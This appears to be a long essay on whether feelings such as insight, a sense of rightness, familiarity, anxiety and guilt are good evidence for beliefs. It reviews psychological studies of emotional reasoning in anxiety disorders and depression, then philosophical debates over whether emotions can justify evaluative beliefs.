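In puzzles, answers that come by insight are right more often than other answers. Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, gave people puzzles in which they had to find one word that goes with three others, such as "box" for "fire", "mail" and "lunch". Answers that people said had come to them by insight were correct 63% of the time, compared with 38% for those they said they had worked out step by step. The gaps were similar for two other kinds of puzzle.

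*Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* (Threadgold, Marsh and Ball, 2018) describes a likely reason for the accuracy gap between insight and analysis. An insight tends to come complete or not at all, while someone working step by step can run out of time and guess. Some of the wrong answers attributed to analysis may come from people who hadn't finished it, so the gap doesn't mean that insight is a better method.

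The feeling may also reflect how easily the answer came. In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) gave 377 students four puzzles, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down by moving only three of them. They asked for the first move each student thought of, and later how much the solution had felt like an Aha. The strongest Ahas came from students whose first move was already correct, which conflicts with the traditional view that an Aha marks the moment when someone stuck on the wrong approach suddenly sees the right one. Wiley and Miller suggest that people infer an Aha from cues such as speed and pleasure. They can't rule out that some students had changed their approach before they wrote anything down.

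The students gave higher Aha ratings to correct answers than to wrong ones on all four puzzles, though they received no feedback. By the definition of evidence used here, an Aha is therefore some evidence that a puzzle solution is right, but not proof. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, found that people also have Ahas about wrong solutions, though these are weaker on average. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, produced false Ahas on purpose. They first got people thinking about a topic, then gave them an anagram that looked like a word on that topic but had a different solution. People often mistook it for the expected word and felt an Aha.

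Puzzles are also a favourable setting for insight, because someone who thinks of "box" can check it against all three words in a couple of seconds. A sudden conviction about free will, or about what a manager is planning, can't be checked that way. The Nobel Prize-winning mathematician John Nash believed for a time that aliens had recruited him to save the world. Asked why, he said these ideas "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did." The feeling was perhaps a good guide in mathematics, where he could follow it with a proof.

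### The feeling of rightness

An answer can feel right without an "Aha!" moment. Suppose a shop cuts the price of a £100 coat by 20% and later raises it by 20%. The price falls to £80, then rises by 20% of £80, which is £16, to £96. Yet many people quickly think the coat is back at its original price.

In experiments published in 2011, the psychologist Valerie Thompson and colleagues asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. When the first answer felt very right, people spent less time reconsidering it and were less likely to change it. The *feeling of rightness* was stronger when the answer had come quickly, but it was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct.

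Thompson's explanation is that people use the feeling to decide whether a problem needs more thought, and stop when it is strong. This could explain why intelligent people make mistakes that they could easily correct. Someone who can calculate 20% of £80 won't do so if "the same price" already feels right. The link might partly be due to differences between problems, since one that looks easy could produce both a strong feeling and little rethinking. Either way, the practical difficulty is that people check their answers least when they feel most sure of them.

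The employee probably thought of dismissal first. If that explanation felt right straight away, she may never have considered the other reasons a manager might call a meeting.

### When ease is a good sign

Hassan and Barber note that ease and truth often go together in everyday life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment which suggests that people can unlearn this. After participants had learned to associate ease with falsehood, repetition made statements seem less true to them.

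Familiar statements are often true, partly because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose you ask twenty neighbours which day the council collects the bins. Those who know will all say Tuesday, and those who are mistaken will name various days. "Tuesday" will soon be the most familiar answer, and you would be sensible to trust it. But if one mistaken neighbour posts "bins on Thursday!" in the group chat every morning, "Thursday" will become just as familiar, even though you have heard it from only one person.

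Familiarity is a useful sign of truth when each repetition comes from someone who learned the claim independently, but much less useful when the claim is easy to repeat without checking it. An advertiser can repeat a slogan a thousand times, and a worried person can repeat a thought as often, without any new evidence. The experiments used statements written by other people, so they do not show that silently repeating a worry makes it seem truer. But if repeated statements seem truer because they are easier to process, repeating a worry should have the same effect. An expert's quick sense of what to do is different, because years of feedback may have shaped it.

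People do not seem very good at noticing whether most of the statements they are shown are true or false. Ye and colleagues found that the effect was about the same size in studies of either kind. It was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17 standard deviations compared with 0.41 for ordinary statements. This may be because people read headlines more warily, but researchers had also taken less care to choose headlines that could plausibly be either true or false.

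### Warnings and early checks

The most promising remedy is to judge whether a statement is true when first reading it. In most experiments, people first read the statements passively or rated something else, such as how interesting they were. In Ye and colleagues' data, the later effect of repetition was 0.42 standard deviations when people first did an unrelated task, but only 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, when they first rated the statements' truth.

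*An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) found that judging a false statement's accuracy on first reading helped people resist the effect of repetition if they already knew enough to recognise it as false. Judging early may prompt them to use that knowledge before the statement becomes familiar. People who know nothing about the subject have little to check the statement against. Some people may also just remember their first rating and repeat it, which would make them more consistent but no better at resisting the effect of repetition. In either case, the benefit seems to fade after about two days.

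General warnings have worked less well. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies with and without a warning that some statements might be false, whether the warning came before the first reading or before the final judgement. One experiment they discuss, by Jalbert and colleagues, found a warning before the first reading helped. The comparison across studies may have missed a real benefit, since many researchers did not report whether they had given a warning.

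Telling people that a particular statement is false works much better. On average, it reversed the effect, so that people rated those statements as less true than new ones. The method seems to matter, since corrections after reading and information that a source was unreliable reduced belief, while labels such as "disputed" made no reliable difference. There are only a handful of results for each method, though, and all the methods depend on someone else knowing the answer. Nobody can yet give the employee a correction about tomorrow's meeting, but she can ask what evidence she has the first time she thinks of being dismissed, without waiting for the thought to recur.

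## Do anxious and depressed people reason from their feelings more than others?

Everyone sometimes takes a feeling as a sign of how things are. Clinical psychologists suspect that people with anxiety disorders do this more than others, and that the habit helps keep them anxious. To test this, they have mostly asked people to imagine scenes in which they do or don't feel anxious, and to rate how dangerous each scene is.

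### The form of the inference

The employee reasons that she would feel anxious if she were in danger, so because she feels anxious, she must be in danger. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Lommen, Engelhard and Arntz (2015), in *Omdat het zo voelt* ("Because it feels that way"), compare it to seeing a tail and concluding that it must belong to a dog, even though cats have tails too.

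An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. She could make hers valid by reversing her first premise to "If I feel anxious, I am in danger," but that premise is false for anyone who has worried about an exam and passed it. The original premise isn't always true either, since someone asleep in a room filling with carbon monoxide is in danger and feels nothing. An invalid argument can still give its conclusion some support, but it can't prove it.

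People who reason from their feelings don't seem to be worse at logic in general. Berle and Moulds gave 118 students puzzles about rules such as "an hour of study each night brings a distinction." The students chose which cards to turn over to check whether the rule was false. The right cards were those for someone who had studied and someone who had not got a distinction. Students who did well on the puzzles relied on their feelings about as much as the others did, and slightly more on two measures.

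### How the conclusion feeds the feeling

This mistake may do more harm than most because its conclusion is frightening. The employee feels dread, infers that she is in danger, and so feels more dread, which then seems to confirm the danger. Engelhard and Arntz (2005), in *The fallacy of ex-consequentia reasoning and the persistence of PTSD*, suggest that this is why people fail to recognise false alarms. Someone who hears a smoke alarm can look for a fire and relax if there is none. But if they took the noise itself as proof of a fire, looking around would not reassure them.

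The circle can start before anything has happened. *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology* (Gangemi, Dahò and Mancini, 2021) quotes an example from Beck and his co-authors in which a patient expects to feel anxious when asking for a date and concludes that there must be something to fear.

Dread that feeds on itself can still level off. If each extra point of dread makes the danger seem worse, and this adds another half a point of dread, then a shock of 10 points adds 5 more, then 2.5, and so on, until the total levels off at 20. If each point adds 0.9 of a point instead, the total levels off at 100. These numbers are only an illustration, but a modest difference in how much people trust their feelings could similarly lead to a large difference in how anxious they become.

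### The lift in Maastricht

Arntz, Rauner and van den Hout published the first test of this idea in 1995. They studied 52 people with spider phobia, 41 with panic disorder, 38 with social phobia, 31 with other anxiety disorders, and 24 with no disorder.

Each person read short scripts and imagined being in them. *Is there evidence that emotional reasoning processing underlies emotional disorders in adults?* (Paredes-Mealla, Martínez-Borba and colleagues, 2022) reproduces one in which you are in a full lift in a Maastricht department store, and it is getting harder to breathe. The script has four endings.

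| | Without anxiety | With anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A passenger you have liked for some time falls into your arms, and you smile. | You suddenly become very anxious. |
| **Dangerous** | The lift gets stuck, the ventilator stops and two people faint. One is the passenger you like, who falls into your arms, and you smile. | The lift gets stuck, two people faint, and you suddenly become very anxious. |

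Three other stories also had four endings each, making 16 scripts in all. After each script, people marked how dangerous the situation was on a 100-millimetre line. They also rated things like how unpleasant it was, but only to make the purpose of the study less obvious.

The emotional reasoning score is the average danger rating for the endings with anxiety minus the average for the endings without it. Suppose someone rates the safe endings 20 without anxiety and 45 with it, and the dangerous endings 70 without it and 75 with it. Their average is 60 with anxiety and 45 without it, so their score is 15. Someone who judged only by the facts of the scene would score zero, however dangerous they thought stuck lifts were.

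All four patient groups gave higher danger ratings when the ending included anxiety. The ratings of people without a disorder rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. That group of 24 is too small to show that healthy people never reason this way, but the patients' ratings rose significantly more than theirs.

Neither the type of anxiety disorder nor the subject of the script made a clear difference. For example, people with panic disorder also reasoned from anxiety when they imagined an awkward social occasion. This suggests a general habit rather than a sensitivity to what each person fears. The scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.75 when people repeated the task two to six weeks later.

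### Veterans, children and other feelings

Other researchers have since adapted the scripts for different people and feelings. *Emotion- and intrusion-based reasoning in Vietnam veterans* (Engelhard, Macklin and colleagues, 2001) compared 15 veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder and 15 without it. Both groups judged danger from the facts in the script, but only those with the disorder also inferred it from anxiety and from intrusions, which are unwanted memories that come to mind involuntarily. For example, a veteran who suddenly remembers an ambush while shopping might conclude that the shop is unsafe.

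Children who have no disorder also reason from anxiety. Muris, Merckelbach and van Spauwen (2003), in *The emotional reasoning heuristic in children*, found this in 101 schoolchildren when a script described a safe situation. The effect was stronger in children who were generally anxious or afraid of anxiety itself. *Emotional reasoning and parent-based reasoning in normal children* (2004) found it again in 508 children aged 7 to 13, who also took a parent's anxiety as a sign of danger. That is often sensible, because the parent may have noticed something the child has not. According to Gangemi and colleagues, emotional reasoning declines as children's thinking matures between the ages of 10 and 13, so the people at risk may be those who never grow out of it.

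Disgust can have a similar effect. Verwoerd, van Hout and de Jong (2016), in *Disgust- and anxiety-based emotional reasoning in non-clinical fear of vomiting*, compared 35 people with a strong fear of vomiting with 38 who had little. When a script included disgust or anxiety, both groups rated the danger higher, by similar amounts. The groups differed clearly only when rating the risk of becoming ill, and disgust accounted for most of that difference. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people afraid of contamination also inferred a risk of illness from disgust more strongly than others did.

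People may even infer danger from their own behaviour. *Behavior as information* (Gangemi, Mancini and van den Hout, 2012) describes one researcher's patient with panic disorder, who said he had clearly been losing control, because he had run out of the room so fast. The researchers rewrote the scripts to include *safety behaviours*, things people do to prevent a feared outcome, such as leaving or washing their hands. In one script, you are cooking with a small infected wound on your hand and remember a documentary that said this was harmless. You then either carry on cooking or wash your hands again and again. The table shows the average danger ratings out of 10 across all the scripts.

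| Group | With a safety behaviour | Without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder (31 people) | 4.38 | 3.33 | 1.05 |
| Panic disorder (22) | 5.10 | 4.00 | 1.10 |
| Social phobia (17) | 5.40 | 4.33 | 1.07 |
| No disorder (31) | 2.76 | 2.43 | 0.33 |

The difference among people with no disorder could easily be due to chance. If patients do reason this way, avoiding things could make their fear worse. The employee might call in sick and then conclude that the meeting must be serious because she is avoiding it.

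People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts and repeat acts such as checking and washing, and they often fear being responsible for harm. Gangemi and colleagues describe an exploratory study in which Lommen and others found that these patients inferred danger from anxiety about as much as people with other anxiety disorders did. Only the patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder also rated scenes as more dangerous when the script mentioned a feeling of responsibility. However, the healthy people in this study reasoned from anxiety too, at least when the scene was safe.

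That result makes the contrast between patients and healthy people less clear than it was in 1995, but Paredes-Mealla and colleagues' review of nine studies does not include it. They searched for research published up to September 2022, and the newest study they included was from 2016. Researchers in the Netherlands and Australia carried out eight of the nine, and most participants were young women. The reviewers concluded that emotional reasoning plays a part in anxiety disorders, but the studies are small and come from few research groups.

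### What an imagined feeling tells the reader

Another problem is that the scripts' endings often differ in more than the feeling. When the lift is safe, the ending without anxiety has something pleasant happen, and you smile. In the anxious ending, you are still in a crowded lift where it is getting hard to breathe, and nothing suggests that all is well.

Berle and colleagues gave 36 patients a script with a similar flaw, in which you are walking to the shops and feel hot and a little weak. In the calm version, you remind yourself that it is a very hot day. In the anxious version, you start to feel anxious, with no mention of the weather. Across all the scripts, patients rated the danger about 17 points out of 100 higher in the anxious versions. Some of that difference may come from the missing explanation rather than the anxiety.

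Even if the endings matched in every other way, the anxiety might be a reasonable clue, because readers know only what is in the script. If a novelist writes that a character feels sudden terror on entering a lift, we expect something to go wrong. In one of the scripts about vomiting, you notice an odd feeling in your stomach during a run, then suddenly feel disgusted once you are back home. Someone who takes this to mean nausea could reasonably think illness is more likely.

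These objections apply to both patients and healthy people, so they don't easily explain why the patients' ratings rose more. But patients may mean something different by "dangerous". A person with panic disorder who imagines becoming very anxious in a lift may expect a panic attack, and past experience may make that a reasonable prediction. Engelhard and colleagues found that much of the effect in veterans depended on how uncontrollable the situation seemed, as we would expect if people were partly rating the risk of losing control.

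The study of safety behaviours included a check that partly answers these objections. Eighteen therapists rated the scripts, and they did not see more danger when the person in the script fled or washed. So people can read the scripts without treating the behaviour as a clue to danger. However, the researchers told the therapists to judge objectively, but told the patients to imagine the events happening to them.

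Gangemi and colleagues argue that the effect could be stronger in real life, where people actually have the feeling or carry out the behaviour. It could also be weaker, because someone in a real lift can look at the control panel, listen to the motor and see whether the other passengers are worried.

### Experiments with real feelings

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving people a real feeling that has nothing to do with the scene. Gangemi, Mancini and van den Hout did this with guilt in 2007. They asked 120 people to write about an event from their lives that involved guilt, anxiety or neither. The participants then imagined going to a pub with friends while their parents were away, and realising that they might not have checked the shutters at home. They estimated how likely a burglary was and how bad it would be.

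People who had written about guilt thought a burglary was more likely and would be more serious than people who had written about anxiety did. This difference appeared mainly among people who often felt guilty. The guilt came from an old memory, so it could not have been a clue about the shutters. This is better evidence of emotional reasoning than the scripts alone.

It is less clear that guilt-prone people trust their guilt more than others do. Paredes-Mealla and colleagues report that guilt-prone participants also reacted with more intense guilt, so they may just have had a stronger feeling to reason from. None of the participants were patients, so the experiment can't show that obsessive-compulsive disorder works this way.

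In *Listen to your heart beat and shiver!*, Muris, Mayer and Bervoets (2010) asked 81 children aged 9 to 13 to judge ambiguous situations while listening through headphones to what they thought was their own heartbeat, or to an African drum. They saw more threat when they heard the heartbeat, whatever their usual level of anxiety. The children may have taken the heartbeat as a sign that they were afraid, but any heartbeat might sound more ominous than a drum.

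### What about depression?

A depressed person might reason "I feel sad, so I must have failed," or "I feel despondent, so the situation must be hopeless." Anxiety typically involves judging that there is danger, but depression has no single typical judgement, so Berle and Moulds asked students for several ratings, including how negative a situation was and how incompetent it suggested they were.

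In their first study, Berle and Moulds compared 42 students who had symptoms of low mood (*dysphoria*) with 28 who had very few. Both groups gave worse ratings when the script included an unhappy feeling, and the groups did not differ reliably. The largest difference was in ratings of incompetence, but it was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

In the second study, of 118 students, those with more depressive symptoms were slightly more likely to infer from a bad feeling that they were incompetent, pathetic or inadequate. The correlations were between 0.23 and 0.33, but fell to 0.10 or less when Berle and Moulds took anxiety into account. These figures suggest that anxiety explains most of the link, although Berle and Moulds say in their discussion that it does not explain the link.

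Berle and Moulds then compared 27 people who were currently depressed with 51 who were not, and again found no reliable difference. Of the 51, 26 had been depressed in the past. They rated the situation as more unfortunate and more negative than people who had never been depressed did, but with this many ratings, two differences could appear by chance.

Depressed people may still reason from their feelings more than others do. The depressed group scored higher on average on every rating, but with groups of this size, a study has a good chance of detecting only a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more.

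Some of the ratings also seem poorly suited to the question. Sadness is unpleasant, so a situation is worse when you feel sad in it, and someone can rate it more negatively without inferring anything from the feeling. In the second study, adding an unhappy feeling raised ratings of how negative or unfortunate the situation was by more than 30 points out of 100, but ratings of how worthless or incompetent the student was by less than 20. The smaller figures are probably closer to what the task is meant to measure.

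Any real difference between anxiety and depression may come from what people pay attention to. Berle and Moulds suggest that anxious people watch both their surroundings and their own feelings for signs of threat, while depressed people think more about past losses and failures. A depressed person might therefore base her belief that she is a failure on the memory of losing a job rather than on her current feelings.

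### Does the habit keep people anxious?

Most of these studies tested people only once, so they can't show whether emotional reasoning causes anxiety, anxiety causes emotional reasoning, or something else causes both. They also tested only the half of the circle in which anxiety makes a situation seem dangerous.

If the circle keeps people anxious, those who reason more from their feelings should have more symptoms later. Berle and Moulds retested 106 of their students after eight weeks and found that emotional reasoning did not predict later depression or anxiety once they accounted for earlier symptoms, though they mention a study of children and adolescents in which it did predict later anxiety. Anxiety can also improve during therapy while most emotional reasoning scores hardly change, which is hard to explain if emotional reasoning keeps people anxious.

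A more direct test is to change the habit of reasoning from feelings and see what happens to the fear. Lommen and others tried this in 2013 with 58 people who were afraid of spiders. Everyone completed 60 short scenarios on a computer. Whether things turned out well depended on the facts of the scene for one group, and on whether the person in the scene felt anxious for the other.

Emotional reasoning scores fell by about 13 points among people who had learned to go by the facts and did not change in the other group. Those who had learned to go by the facts also rated a spider as less dangerous, and the difference was still there the next day among the 31 people who came back. But they were no more willing to approach a spider, so the training seems to have changed what people said about spiders more than how they behaved. The training also used scenarios like those in the test, so people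 may partly have learned which answers the researchers wanted.

### Why anxious people go on trusting the feeling

People usually give a feeling less weight when they learn that something irrelevant caused it. In *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk* (1998), Gasper and Clore examined whether this is also true of people with high trait anxiety, meaning people who are anxious much of the time.

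In the first experiment, blaming their anxiety on something irrelevant led people with low trait anxiety to make lower estimates of risk, but it made no difference to people with high trait anxiety. The second experiment suggested that people discount a feeling only when it is out of character for them. A calm person who feels anxious looks for a cause and readily accepts that it might be the coffee, whereas an anxious person is used to the feeling and may think it would be there with or without the coffee.

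The third experiment suggests that anxious people can discount their anxiety when judging risk if they first think about what the judgement should rest on. When Gasper and Clore led people to treat facts as the proper basis, attributing the anxiety to something else helped everyone discount it. It did not help everyone when people were led to rely on feelings instead. These experiments use the same general approach as the early studies of mood and life satisfaction, whose effects later researchers struggled to repeat, so they are worth repeating with more people.

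Gangemi and colleagues argue that people put more faith in a passing feeling when it matches one they have often. Yet a feeling that is there most of the time is usually weaker evidence about any particular situation, like a car alarm that goes off every night. If the employee is usually calm, remembering her bad night's sleep may be enough to make her doubt her dread. If she is anxious before every meeting, she has more reason to doubt it but may find it harder to do so. She might do better to ask first what she knows about this meeting, and then why she feels so bad.

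## Can an emotion ever be good evidence?

When we advise the employee to start from what she knows about the meeting, we assume that her dread isn't part of that knowledge. Her dread could be evidence if people feel dread more often before dismissals than before other meetings. Some emotions surely pass this kind of test. For example, people feel more fear on cliff edges than in armchairs.

Philosophers ask the harder question of whether an emotion could give someone a good reason to believe something even if they have never checked how often such emotions are right. We trust our eyes without checking their record first, as when we see a table in the room and believe it is there. Philosophers disagree about whether fear, anger and guilt deserve similar trust.

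### What would the emotion be evidence for?

Philosophers who trust emotions usually claim that emotions support *evaluative* beliefs, which are beliefs about whether something is good or bad in some way, such as "that remark was offensive". They do not usually claim that fear of a dog shows that it will bite. Cowan's *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness* describes James, who tells colleagues at a Christmas party intimate details about his partner and is then overcome with guilt. James knows from memory what he said, but he might learn from his guilt that it was wrong to say it.

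The word "dangerous" mixes the two kinds of belief. Calling a dog dangerous implies that it may well hurt someone, which is a prediction, and that the injury would matter, which is an evaluation. Whether something is dangerous also depends on who is at risk. Mitchell points out in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* that a house spider is dangerous to flies but not usually to people.

Suppose two employees are equally likely to lose their jobs at tomorrow's meeting, but one already has a better offer. The meeting threatens only the other. Dread could therefore be a good guide to how much someone's job matters to her but a poor guide to whether she will lose it. "They are going to dismiss me" is almost entirely a prediction, so it is not the sort of belief these philosophers mainly have in mind. The employee can miss this if she concludes that the meeting is "dangerous" and then takes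 the word to mean that dismissal is likely.

### Seeing danger

Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, defends the *perceptual theory*, which holds that having an emotion is perceiving a value, or something very like it. If a huge dog leaps at you on a mountain lane, you see and hear it, and in fearing it you are also aware of it as dangerous. Milona, in *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, quotes a similar account from Sabine Döring. On this account, when someone feels indignant at a carer who punishes a toddler harshly, the punishment seems unjust to them, much as a cat seems to be on the mat when they see it there.

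Supporters of the theory disagree about whether this requires concepts. Tappolet thinks it does not, so a baby can experience something as dangerous without having the idea of danger. In another version, which Cowan associates with Robert Roberts, a person's concepts are part of how things seem to them.

Tappolet argues for the theory by listing what emotions and sight have in common. You cannot decide to be afraid, just as you cannot decide to see snow as orange. Events in the world usually cause both. Both vary by degree, and intense fear may suit a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow. Both can also be mistaken. Philosophers call an emotion *fitting* when its object really has the quality the person experiences it as having. So it is fitting to fear the bull but not a harmless spider.

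If you see a field of blue poppies, you have a reason to believe that they are blue, and you don't have to work this out from other beliefs. Philosophers call this *immediate* justification. It is also *prima facie* justification, because it holds unless something counts against it, such as finding out that you are wearing tinted glasses. Tappolet claims that fear of a dog likewise gives you prima facie justification for believing that the dog is fearsome. She adds that this is a minimal status and not hard to attain.

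If she is right, the theory would help with an old problem. People defend one value judgement by appealing to another, and eventually they have no further judgement to appeal to. Cowan suggests that emotions could supply the starting points, as observations do for beliefs about the physical world, without our having to suppose a special faculty of moral intuition. But he accepts that the theory does not guarantee this, since emotions could resemble perceptions in many ways and still fail to justify beliefs.

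### Fear of a spider you know is harmless

A man may know that the spider in his bath is harmless and still be afraid of it. Philosophers call an emotion *recalcitrant* when it persists despite the person's contrary judgement. Such cases are a problem for the view that emotions are judgements. If the man's fear were a judgement that the spider is dangerous, he would be judging it both dangerous and harmless, and he does not seem that confused.

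The perceptual theory explains his state better. A straight stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight, and she is not contradicting herself. The comparison also allows the emotion to be right and the judgement wrong. Tappolet mentions a person who feels afraid on a street at night and judges that there is nothing to fear, but who may be in danger.

The analogy is imperfect because we criticise the man but not the person looking at the stick. The philosopher Bennett Helm objected that seeing the stick as bent is not at all irrational, whereas a recalcitrant fear does seem to be. Michael Brady added that the man ought to change either his fear or his judgement, while someone looking at an optical illusion has no such duty.

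Tappolet replies that people can retrain their emotions but hardly their eyesight. The man cannot immediately stop being afraid, but therapy or new surroundings might change what frightens him, so it makes sense to ask him to try. Even rhesus monkeys, which seem to have an inborn readiness to fear snakes, begin to fear them only after seeing other monkeys do so.

This explains why we might urge the man to work on his fear, but not why the fear is irrational now. We also urge people to improve their posture without thinking that slouching is irrational. The contrast with the senses isn't entirely sharp either. Milona describes someone whose irrational beliefs about the paranormal have led them to hear creaking noises as voices. If we can criticise that person for how things sound to them, perceptions can be unjustified in the same indirect way as emotions.

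### "Why are you afraid?"

Brady also objects that emotions lack the authority of perceptions in ordinary conversation. Drawing on Cowan and Tappolet, who both reply to it, we can set out the argument as follows:

1. If someone asks why you think a ball is green, "I can see it" is normally a good answer.
2. If someone asks why you think a dog is dangerous, "I'm afraid of it" is not a good answer. They can reasonably ask why you are afraid.
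3. To answer that, you have to mention facts about the dog, such as its sharp teeth and short temper.
4. These facts justify both your fear and your belief that the dog is dangerous.
5. So the facts justify the belief, and the fear does not.

Mitchell denies that we can always ask for such reasons. It would be odd to ask a woman at a funeral why she is sad that her relative has died, not only because it would be rude but because her grief already seems justified. Mitchell accepts that the question is usually reasonable, but he thinks this is because emotions can go wrong in more ways than sight can. A frightened person can be wrong about the dog, and also about what it could do to him in particular.

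Grief is an unusually favourable example, however, because this woman's grief expresses how much she cared, which is partly why the death is a loss to her. The employee's dread has no such connection with the company's plans.

Cowan accepts the first four steps and rejects the conclusion. He grants that James's guilt can justify a belief only if James has good reason to believe that he revealed the details. But that belief is only about what James said. On Cowan's view, James's guilt justifies the further belief that revealing them was wrong, and James does not first need to justify a principle from which this follows. When people ask James for his reasons, he mentions the facts because they would ask him to justify his guilt too if he mentioned only that.

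If guilt depends on another belief in this way, it does not provide immediate justification, and Cowan says that his reply keeps the spirit of the view but not the letter. He also admits that James might be able to judge directly from the same facts that he did wrong, without feeling anything. The guilt might then motivate James to make the judgement without justifying it, which is close to what Brady believes.

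Brady does think emotions are useful, because they hold our attention on things that may matter and so lead us to look for reasons. The employee's dread might prompt her to check whether her manager has called other people to meetings this week. Milona doubts that emotions do this by their nature, since fear tends to make people run or fight, and animals feel fear without reflecting on whether it is accurate. Whether attention leads to reflection depends on the person, and the employee might instead spend the evening picturing her dismissal.

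### Can something that needs justifying justify anything?

A related objection is that emotions can themselves be unjustified. Suppose a trustworthy friend tells you that a fierce-looking dog is really a toothless puppy, but you go on believing that it has sharp teeth. Tappolet agrees that your fear is then unjustified. Cowan sets out how someone might use this against the perceptual theory:

1. Emotions can rest on good or bad reasons.
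2. Perceptual experiences cannot. It makes no sense to ask what justifies your experience of seeing red.
3. Only perceptual experiences can justify evaluative beliefs immediately, because they need no justification themselves.
4. So emotions cannot do so.

Cowan challenges the second premise with the example of a novice gold prospector who wants gold so badly that a yellowish pebble looks like gold to him. We can reasonably ask why it looks that way, and the answer counts against his belief. If so, even perceptions can have bad grounds. Against the third premise, Cowan suggests that emotions may not be perceptions but could still, like perceptions, justify beliefs. He can say this only because he has weakened the claim, so that emotions now depend on other beliefs for support but add something those beliefs do not contain.

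Brady has another argument, which starts from what it means to call something dangerous:

1. To judge that a dog is dangerous is partly to judge that fear of it is fitting.
2. So if your fear justified that judgement, it would justify the belief that your fear is fitting.
3. But the mere fact that you are afraid cannot show that you are right to be.
4. So your fear does not justify the judgement.

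Mitchell answers that your reason is the dog as you experience it when you are afraid, which seems to merit the fear, rather than the fact that you are afraid. Some people with a phobia lack this experience, feeling that a spider sets off their repulsion but not that it merits it. This distinction gives people one way to recognise that a fear is misplaced. It will not catch every mistaken fear, though, since the employee's dread may seem to her to be exactly what the invitation merits.

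Cowan compares an emotion to a judge, who can pass sentence on other people but not on herself. Similarly, fear might justify a belief without justifying itself. A belief based on fear can preserve the support the fear gave it but cannot add to that support. So when dread and the belief in danger strengthen each other, the added dread gives no further reason to believe in the danger.

### Is it the way the emotion feels?

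Even if these replies succeed, they don't explain which feature of an emotion would justify a belief. One answer is how the emotion feels. If a remark seems offensive when you are angry, perhaps that alone gives you immediate justification for believing it is, unless you know of something that counts against it. Harrison (2020), in *The prospects of emotional dogmatism*, argues that this answer would justify far too much.

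Her main example, which she takes from Brady, is an interviewer who has a bad feeling about a job candidate. The candidate seems untrustworthy. In one version, the feeling comes from the interviewer's unconscious bias against women. The feeling would still give the interviewer prima facie justification for believing the candidate is untrustworthy, because she seems untrustworthy and the interviewer knows of no reason to doubt it.

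A defender could accept this result and say that the justification is slight and easily lost. Harrison replies with the case of someone who longs to be liked and comes to believe that anyone who remembers their name is very fond of them. They feel joy whenever a person uses it. On the defender's view, the joy gives them no reason to believe that something good has happened as long as they remember that this habit began as wishful thinking, but it does give them a reason once they forget. It is hard to believe that people can improve their reasons by forgetting where a feeling came from.

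Harrison then considers a stricter rule, which requires that you also seem to be aware of whatever makes the belief true. If what makes it true is the candidate's untrustworthiness itself, the rule changes nothing, because the biased interviewer already seems to be aware of that. If it is the ordinary facts that would make her untrustworthy, such as evasive behaviour, the rule excludes the biased interviewer. But it also excludes a person who feels awe at a painting and cannot say what makes it beautiful. Harrison thinks that such awe can support the belief that the painting is beautiful, so she rejects this version too.

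Someone less impressed by unexplained awe could accept the stricter rule. It would suit the employee's case quite well, since she would have to notice something about the invitation, such as an unusual guest list, before her dread could support any belief about it. Harrison objects that under this rule only very basic emotions, like fear of a snake or disgust at spoiled milk, could provide justification.

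She rejects two further versions but does not claim to have ruled out every possible one. She concludes that the way emotions feel is probably not what enables them to justify beliefs immediately, but she does not conclude that they never do so.

### Emotions that people have trained

Another possible answer is that emotions justify beliefs when they are reliable. Brady doubts that many are reliable enough. Fear works on the principle "better safe than sorry", so people often feel it before they have good evidence of danger. Milona replies that fear is more like a guard dog than a smoke alarm, because it usually fades when we learn more. For example, a walker frightened by rustling in the bushes stops being afraid on learning that it was the wind. Many everyday fears fade in this way, but recalcitrant fears persist despite what we learn.

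In *Affective Justification*, Harrison (2021) argues that an emotion can be reliable and still not justify a belief. She imagines a worker who feels anxious on the days when work gives them good reason to be anxious. By coincidence, they drink strong coffee on those mornings, and the coffee causes the anxiety. The anxiety is a reliable sign of a bad day, but it is not a response to anything at work. Harrison concludes that it does not justify the worker in believing that there is reason to be anxious that day.

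She builds instead on J. Adam Carter's proposal that emotions justify beliefs when both the emotion and the belief come from a person's *competence*. The person must tend to feel the emotion when it is fitting, be good at forming the right belief from it, and be in suitable circumstances. A competent archer can miss the target in a storm, and a person's emotions may be a good guide except when the person is under extreme pressure.

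Harrison adds that people learn this competence, and that it may cover only one kind of situation. A specialist in dog behaviour, after years of watching dogs, may feel fear only when a dog is dangerous. Her fear can then justify her belief, even if she cannot say what she noticed. But she may be very bad at judging when to fear other things, and in those cases her fear does not justify her beliefs. The competence requirement also excludes the biased interviewer, because prejudice is not a competence.

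The justification is still immediate, because the specialist does not need to know she has this skill or to reason from it. Harrison compares her to an experienced wine taster who recognises a merlot by its taste, while a beginner drinking the same wine can only guess.

Harrison cites a 2009 study by Pollak and colleagues as evidence that people learn in this way. In the study, children who had suffered physical abuse recognised angry expressions earlier, and from less information, than other children did. They had no such advantage with other expressions, and they were not simply more inclined to answer "angry". Harrison thinks it very plausible that these children have also learned when to be afraid, and that their fear can justify the belief that they are in danger.

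The study supports the idea that experience trains people for particular situations, but it tested whether children could recognise anger and not whether their fear was fitting. A child who is quick to spot anger may be right to fear an abusive parent, yet wrong to fear an irritated teacher who would never hurt anyone. For the same reason, Harrison's account needs some way to tell where a learned competence stops. (Her view also bears on the anger of people whose complaints others dismiss.)

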